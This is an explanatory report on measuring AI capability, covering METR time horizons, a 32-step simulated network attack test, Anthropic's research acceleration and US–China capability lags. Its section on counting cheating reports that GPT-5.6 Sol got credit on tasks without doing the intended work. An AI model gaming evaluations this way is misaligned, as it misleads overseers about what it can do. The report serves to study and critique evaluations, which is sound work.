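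Only successful attempts count toward a task's recorded length. If two people finish a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, its recorded length is six hours, which probably makes it look easier than it is. METR still thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, because its contractors are new to each project, whereas a professional would already know it. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

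METR then uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR checks that the token budget was large enough. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

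success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes has the same effect on the odds of success as going from one hour to two hours.

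### A curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points are enough to work out the whole curve. The first makes h 289 minutes. At the second, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or 0.585:

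success = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^0.585)

| Time a person needs | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies Opus 4.5's odds of failure by only 1.5 (2^0.585). The model therefore has a fair chance of completing tasks much longer than its horizon, and still fails quite often on much shorter ones.

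Another model could have the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve. If its b were 1, its 80% horizon would be 72 minutes instead of 27, but its chance of completing an eight-hour task would be 38% instead of 43%. That model would be the better choice for someone who needs short jobs done reliably.

The curve can also hide odd results. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that Opus 4.5 succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The fitted curve gives 53–63% for the first group and 33–53% for the second. It always falls as tasks get longer, so it can't show a model doing better on longer tasks. The commenter also suggests that failures on tasks of less than a minute held down the 80% horizon. A few such failures flatten the curve, which moves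 the 80% point towards shorter tasks.

### What a horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long the model works. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go and have to look up less.

A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every five-hour task. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where running it again would help.

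A model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do every eight-hour job. METR's tasks cover a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour task in the suite is also closer to a day's work for a new contractor than to a day's work for an employee who knows the project well.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

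Many users want to know the 99% horizon, since they need a model to work nearly every time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result.

### New tasks change the gaps between models

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old and new horizons, given here in minutes with 95% intervals:

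| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. Comparing Opus 4.5's new value with GPT-5's old one would give a ratio of 2.3. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting in March, which changed the values again.

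The new tasks also made progress look faster. For models since 2024, METR's estimate of the leading horizon's doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is hard to avoid when nobody has defined exactly which tasks the suite should represent.

METR changed its harness software at the same time, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect. It ran five models on the original tasks under both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78, so Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times. Chance may explain much of this, but in a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. On the new suite, o3's horizon was almost the same under both, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR thinks the change of software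 had a small effect compared with the new tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon, a suite needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By 2026, METR was running short of tasks that models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

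A few tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of late 2025, and argues that one or two extra successes there would significantly lengthen a horizon. If those 14 tasks alone determined Opus 4.5's horizon, with b fixed at 0.585, going from seven successes to nine would raise the odds of success from 1 to 1.8 and make the horizon 2.7 times as long (1.8^(1/0.585)). The actual effect is smaller because the other tasks also affect the fitted curve. The essay adds that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on the kinds of machine-learning and security problems in METR's suite.

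Opus 4.5's first published interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR didn't believe the upper end. Claude Opus 4.6 then got a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. He concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up that winter or whether the jump was a statistical artefact.

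A calculation shows why the existing tasks couldn't settle the question. Suppose two models have true horizons of 20 and 80 hours, and both have a b of 0.585. They should complete 63% and 79% of eight-hour tasks, respectively. With 31 such tasks and one attempt at each, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points if the results are treated as independent. A 16-point gap could easily arise by chance, so these tasks couldn't reliably distinguish the two models even though one horizon is four times the other.

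Some comparisons between models are still useful despite the wide intervals, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. A reply to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, apparently from METR's staff, makes this point and says that differences between models are generally significant. It concedes that the shortage of long tasks is a problem and that Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure.

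In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. If two leading models both have horizons above 16 hours, the chart can show that both are good at long tasks, but it is weak evidence about which is better.

### How to count cheating

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing the work the task was meant to test.

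Differences this large don't require a model to cheat on most tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person ten hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Taking b as 0.585 again, the horizon implied by these ten tasks depends on how the tester counts the cheating:

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 hours |
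| Leaves those runs out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 33 hours |
| As success | 8 of 10 (80%) | 107 hours |

The success rate doubles, but the horizon becomes 21 times as long, because the curve is so shallow that a modest change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. The three values for Sol have a similar spread, with the highest at least 24 times the lowest.

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving these runs out may make the remaining tasks too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard.

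The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Against Opus 4.6's 12 hours, Sol could look slightly weaker, six times better or more than 22 times better. METR considered none of its measurements of Sol robust. To find out whether Sol can do long tasks without exploiting loopholes, it would be more useful to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks than to choose among the three numbers.

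### METR's November 2026 report

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published updated time horizons and a capability index, the MCI, for publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

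*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is over three times Opus 4.6's horizon from February. It is shorter than two of Sol's three values from June, although Astra is the newer model and clearly beat Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Sol's values came from an earlier test with a serious cheating problem, so comparing them with Astra's figure wouldn't show which model is better at long tasks.

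Faisal also reports that the leading horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In January METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The new figure falls between these, so on its own it doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down. The figures are also harder to compare because the tasks have changed and a doubling time depends on which models it covers.

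Estimating how long the longest tasks would take experts avoids paying them to spend a week or more on each one, but it adds another source of error. If every estimate is twice the true time, every horizon doubles and the ratio between any two models stays the same. Comparisons are distorted more when the error grows with task length. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for 20-hour tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would then appear to have one of 40 hours, while an older model's one-hour horizon would still be measured correctly. The newer model would seem one doubling further ahead than it is, which is about 3.6 months of progress at the reported rate.

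Another weakness of METR's original tasks is that software can check their results. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when software can check them, as in coding and mathematics. The original tasks therefore test the kind of work that this training improves most. To address this, METR included open-ended tasks that call for judgement and matter for automating AI research.

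In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Models have become better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's summary, in which no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. If Newsroom America reported both details correctly, a design must be able to clear METR's bar without being good enough for METR's own staff to use.

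Ratings like these can't show how quickly models are improving the way a time horizon can. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it isn't measured in hours, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The ratings also depend on who gives them, and METR's researchers may want different things from an evaluation than researchers elsewhere. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish.

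The results show that a time horizon of a working week doesn't extend to every kind of research task. Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, go further and use data on real work inside AI companies to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do there.

### The Chinese models METR has measured

METR's log of updates lists DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, in November. All the models METR added between then and May 2026 are American, so the log has no time horizon for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and readers can't use it to check CAISI's estimate that the model was about eight months behind.

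For open-weight models, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and reliably. The company also must not keep any data, because METR's tasks are private. METR then prepares the model in the usual way. The log lists only the date of each addition, so anyone comparing one of these models with an American one has to find out which harness and host METR used.

Comparison is also harder because the suite has changed. METR measured all these Chinese models before version 1.1, and in January it recalculated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier when they were released. If a Chinese model has a value only on the original suite, the fair comparison is with American models' values on that suite.

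### Counting the steps of a simulated attack

An autonomy test can follow a model through one long task instead of combining many tasks of different lengths. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a computer network. It has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defence, so nobody tries to detect the model or shut it out.

Testers can report how many steps a model completes on average or how often it completes the whole attack. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same progress. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step, and its run ends the first time it fails:

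| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When a model's chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 95%, the average number of steps it completes nearly doubles, but it completes the whole attack about six times as often. Counting steps is more useful for comparing weaker models, which may never finish an attack and would then all score zero on completions. To judge whether a model can carry out an entire attack by itself, it is better to count completions.

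The same average number of steps can also come from very different behaviour. One model might get stuck after step 16 in all ten of its runs. Another might finish five runs and fail at the first step in the other five. Both average 16 steps, but only the second has shown that it can complete the attack. The first may be missing just one skill, and a harness that gets it past step 17 could take it much further. An average of 16 steps therefore doesn't mean that a model is halfway to being able to complete the attack.

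A few failed runs don't show that a model can't complete the attack. A model with a 20% chance of success on each run would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

A model that completes "The Last Ones" half the time doesn't necessarily have a 20-hour time horizon either. Estimating a time horizon requires results from many tasks, because a model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, as GPT-5's did. Completing the attack shows that a model can link many steps together on an undefended network, but not whether it could avoid detection or recover after a defender locked it out.

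## What broad suites and autonomy tests each establish

CAISI's overall scores show that GPT-5.5 is more capable than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not whether either model could complete UK AISI's simulated network attack by itself. Completing the attack, in turn, wouldn't show that a model is a good chemistry assistant. Broad suites and autonomy tests support different claims:

| | Broad capability suite | Autonomy test |
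|---|---|---|
| What the tester measures | Success on benchmarks from several domains, combined into one score | How long a task, or how many steps of a task, a model completes alone |
| Unit | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI | Hours of skilled human work, steps, or completed runs |
| Domain | Wide, such as mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and hacking | Narrow, mostly software, machine learning and security |
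| Main sources of error | Choice and weighting of benchmarks, and training aimed at them | Few long tasks, the harness and budget, and how testers count cheating |
| Claims it supports | Model A is more capable than model B across these domains | With this harness, the model completes tasks of this kind and length at this rate |
| Claims it doesn't support | Model A can do a particular job without help | Model A is better overall, or can do other work of the same length |

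A company choosing one model for all its staff mostly needs a broad suite, while one that wants to leave an agent working overnight needs an autonomy test, preferably with tasks like its own.

### Predicting a time horizon from general capability

Autonomy tests are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a general capability score could predict a time horizon. Ho and colleagues tried this with the capability scores behind the ECI and METR's horizons from the original suite. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest:

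horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on their original scale. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 5.20 and the predicted horizon is about 181 minutes. The table compares some of the formula's predictions with METR's values from January 2026.

| Model | Capability (C) | Predicted horizon | METR's horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |
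| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |

The predictions for the two OpenAI models are fairly close, but Claude Opus 4's horizon is 2.3 times as long as predicted and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 1.6 times as long. Part of the difference could come from the change of suite, since the formula uses METR's earlier data. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon (138 minutes) and o3's (94 minutes) were shorter than predicted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (56 minutes) was still longer. The Claude models probably exceeded their predictions because they were better at agent work than their general capability suggested, which a single score can't show. Four models with wide error bars aren't enough to prove this.

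Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85, so the formula explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizons. Errors for individual models can still be large, because horizons vary so much. If the logarithms had a standard deviation of 2, a typical model's horizon would be about seven times longer or shorter than the average. The unexplained 15% of the variance would then leave a typical error of a factor of 2.2 (e^(2√0.15)), about the size of the error for Opus 4.

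This error is also too large for ranking the leading models. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 in their horizons.

Single benchmarks mostly predicted time horizons less well than the combined score did. GPQA-Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high value is much easier to get by chance. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. That is surprising for a coding benchmark, since the tasks being predicted were mostly technical, but few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and METR data.

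Estimating general capability from time horizons has the same problem in reverse. Opus 4's horizon of 101 minutes implies a capability of 2.49, almost level with o3. Its score across many benchmarks was 2.26, slightly below that of o3-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model. The estimate based on the time horizon is therefore too high by about 0.23 units, or five to six ECI points.

### Time horizons and real work

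Even an accurately measured time horizon may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam argues this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data on how AI companies use their own models. By his figures, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converts general capability scores into 80% horizons, he gets roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

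OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of research tasks, sorted by the estimated time each task would take a person. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve. The fit in the table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
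| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure exactly, but this is partly luck. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and this calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups.

Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict. Whether this is true may depend on the success rate one chooses. In the table, the 80% horizon barely grows in seven months, but the 50% horizon becomes 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months Faisal reports for METR's leading horizon, but not dramatically. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

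Some of the 33-fold gap comes from how testers measure human time. METR times contractors who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a tenfold difference in speed would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold, and a similar difference at Google would shrink Google's from 41-fold to about fourfold. Naam accepts that this explains part of the gap but points out that both gaps are well over tenfold.

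Another part may come from converting capability scores into horizons. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so his six-hour and nine-hour figures are extrapolations. They were made in much the same way as the prediction that missed Opus 4's horizon by more than a factor of two.

The result also depends on what work a company gives its agents. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent could therefore look more reliable because researchers gave it more monitoring to do, or less reliable because the model had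 improved and they gave it harder work.

METR agrees with much of this criticism and had already warned that its tasks are tidier than most work. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests METR added in November and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Naam credits METR with trying to make its tests more realistic and accepts that its charts may correctly show models' success on METR's own tasks.

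They disagree mainly about whether the trend in METR's time horizons is a good guide to what AI will do in real research. Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't treat an hour of METR's tasks as equivalent to an hour of any other work. But part of his 33-fold gap comes from differences in how people measured or estimated the times, so it doesn't mean that models are 33 times worse in practice.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

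An agent that fails more than half the time can still speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and its failed attempts are worthless, the researcher spends an average of 2.1 hours on the task (0.5 + 0.54 × 3) and works 1.4 times as fast. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher would work only 1.07 times as fast. An autonomy test doesn't measure this speed-up, only how often the agent finishes alone.

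METR tried to estimate the speed-up of a whole company in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic was likely improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

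Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A broad index can track progress after individual benchmarks saturate, but the 1.9 figure is right only if a point on the index represented the same gain in capability in 2026 as in 2024.

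The choice of models changes the result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because METR also used newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Comparisons between companies should exclude such models unless equally recent internal results are available for every company. Otherwise, they would compare one company's future products with its competitors' current ones.

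When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam prefers a third explanation, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models.

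The result also depends on when the faster period begins. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's earlier estimates. If the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times. If it begins with Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times. Opus 4.6 was released only about two months before Mythos Preview, so the second estimate depends heavily on the score of one new model. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods of analysis.

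Time horizons offer a rough check on whether the whole frontier is moving twice as fast. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's, the older rate of 15.5 points a year would double the horizon every 3.9 months, and 28.8 points a year would double it every 2.1 months. The leading horizon reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, which is much closer to the older rate. This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the reported figure covers public models from more than one developer and is probably for a 50% horizon. But it is a reason not to assume that the speedup extends to the whole frontier.

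According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But progress could accelerate further if AI takes over more research tasks.

An index also can't show why progress sped up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into answering the polls, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because individual employees do.

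Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This could fit METR's finding about training compute, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with an 80% share for AI.

Even if METR is right about what caused the speed-up, Claude may be unable to do AI research alone. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

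### Ruling a capability in or out

Some safety decisions depend on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. One success is enough to show that it can, as long as the tester has ruled out cheating.

Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. If a model fails all n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 26% after ten runs, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. Even after 299 failures, the model might succeed with a better harness.

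How well a tester elicits a capability can matter more than how many times they run the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and hundreds more runs with the old settings wouldn't have shown that the model could score that high. Before ruling out a capability, a tester should try several harnesses, including the developer's own, and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse the task. The tester should also raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising, because if it's still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit.

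A broad suite can help testers decide which models need an autonomy test. Suppose regulators are concerned about any model with a time horizon of four hours or more. If predictions from general capability are typically off by a factor of 2.2, a tester who wants a margin of two typical errors should skip the autonomy test only for models with a predicted horizon below about 50 minutes (240/2.2²). Even then, a model trained specifically for agent work might exceed its prediction by more than the margin.

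Tests also stop being useful for ruling out a capability once models pass nearly all of them. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, but that it had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

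METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, went further after reading the November investigation, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

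An estimate of 1.97 can't rule out a factor of two when its uncertainty is much larger than 0.03. A company that uses such a threshold should decide in advance how far below it an estimate has to be, and what to do if the estimate is too close to tell.

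## Turning a gap between countries into months

People who compare the United States and China usually want to know how many months one is behind the other. The capability lag is the number of months between a leading model and the first model from another developer or country with the same measured capability. For Chinese models released in 2026, claimed lags range from a few weeks to eight months.

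### Two ways to calculate a lag

The simpler method is to find the first leading model that scored at least as high as the trailing one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with score S, its lag is D − T, where T is the date a proprietary model first scored S or more. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

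This method depends heavily on individual scores. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that measures when open and closed models first pass various thresholds, warns that the first model to pass one has often been lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky score. Suppose ten closed models and three open ones are equally capable, and the chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about two ECI points. On average, the best closed score will be about 1.4 points higher than the best open one. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, that difference would look like a lag of about a month.

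The other method is to draw a trend line for each country and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason before answering. A model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from its country. One lucky score affects the result less, but a straight line is slow to reflect a sudden jump. It also describes a country's general progress, so it can be inaccurate for that country's newest model.

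### From points to months

With a straight trend line, the conversion is simple:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points the leader gains per year

If the leaders gain 15 ECI points a year, a model that is five points behind is four months behind. If they gain 30 points a year, the same gap is two months. If a follower stays four months behind while the leaders speed up from 15 points a year to 30, its gap grows from five points to ten. Someone who says the gap is widening and someone who says it is steady can therefore both be right, because one is measuring in points and the other in months.

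The leader's speed is uncertain. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 ECI points a year and Anthropic gains 25. A five-point gap equals 4.2 months at OpenAI's pace and 2.4 months at Anthropic's.

The two methods can also give different results for the same data. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. At 15 points a year, eight points would take 6.4 months. Epoch compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

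Part of the reason is probably that progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best closed score jumps from 140 to 150 in January and reaches 153 by May, when an open model scores 145. The closed models first passed 145 in January, so the lag is four months. The gap in May is eight points, five of which come from January's jump going past 145 to 150, which widens the gap without lengthening the lag.

All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, so it depends on the follower's speed. If the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower gains 12, a five-point gap is a backward-looking lag of four months and a forward-looking lag of five months.

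The forward-looking figure matters more for some policy decisions. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. How much time democracies have depends on how fast Chinese developers can catch up. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. This forecast relies on an ECI score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own index.

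### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI estimates a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro with either method. GPT-5, the closest American match, was then about eight months old, and the two countries' trend lines were also about eight months apart.

CAISI gives no margin of error for the eight-month gap, but its scores allow a rough estimate of part of it. V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the leading models gained 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so an error of 28 points equals about half a month. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. CAISI reads DeepSeek's published results as putting V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI scores at 999, higher than V4 Pro by 199 points or about seven times the margin of error.

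The difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. On OTIS-AIME-2025, a mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro scores 97% and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scores 92%. The first American model in CAISI's table to match V4 Pro is GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as V4 Pro, so on this benchmark and among these models V4 Pro has no lag. On CAISI's hacking challenges, V4 Pro scores 32%, and Opus 4.6 had already reached 46%. The lag there is at least two months, and probably longer, since older models outside the table may also have passed 32%. A suite of mathematics and science exams will therefore produce a short lag, and each added benchmark like the hacking challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 will lengthen it.

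Private benchmarks also tend to give longer lags than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months gives six to 12 months, which includes CAISI's estimate of eight. This is only a rough check, because seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks don't count as held-out.

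The post also says that private benchmarks might exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through third-party hosts, some of which run them badly. This doesn't apply to CAISI, which ran V4 Pro on its own servers.

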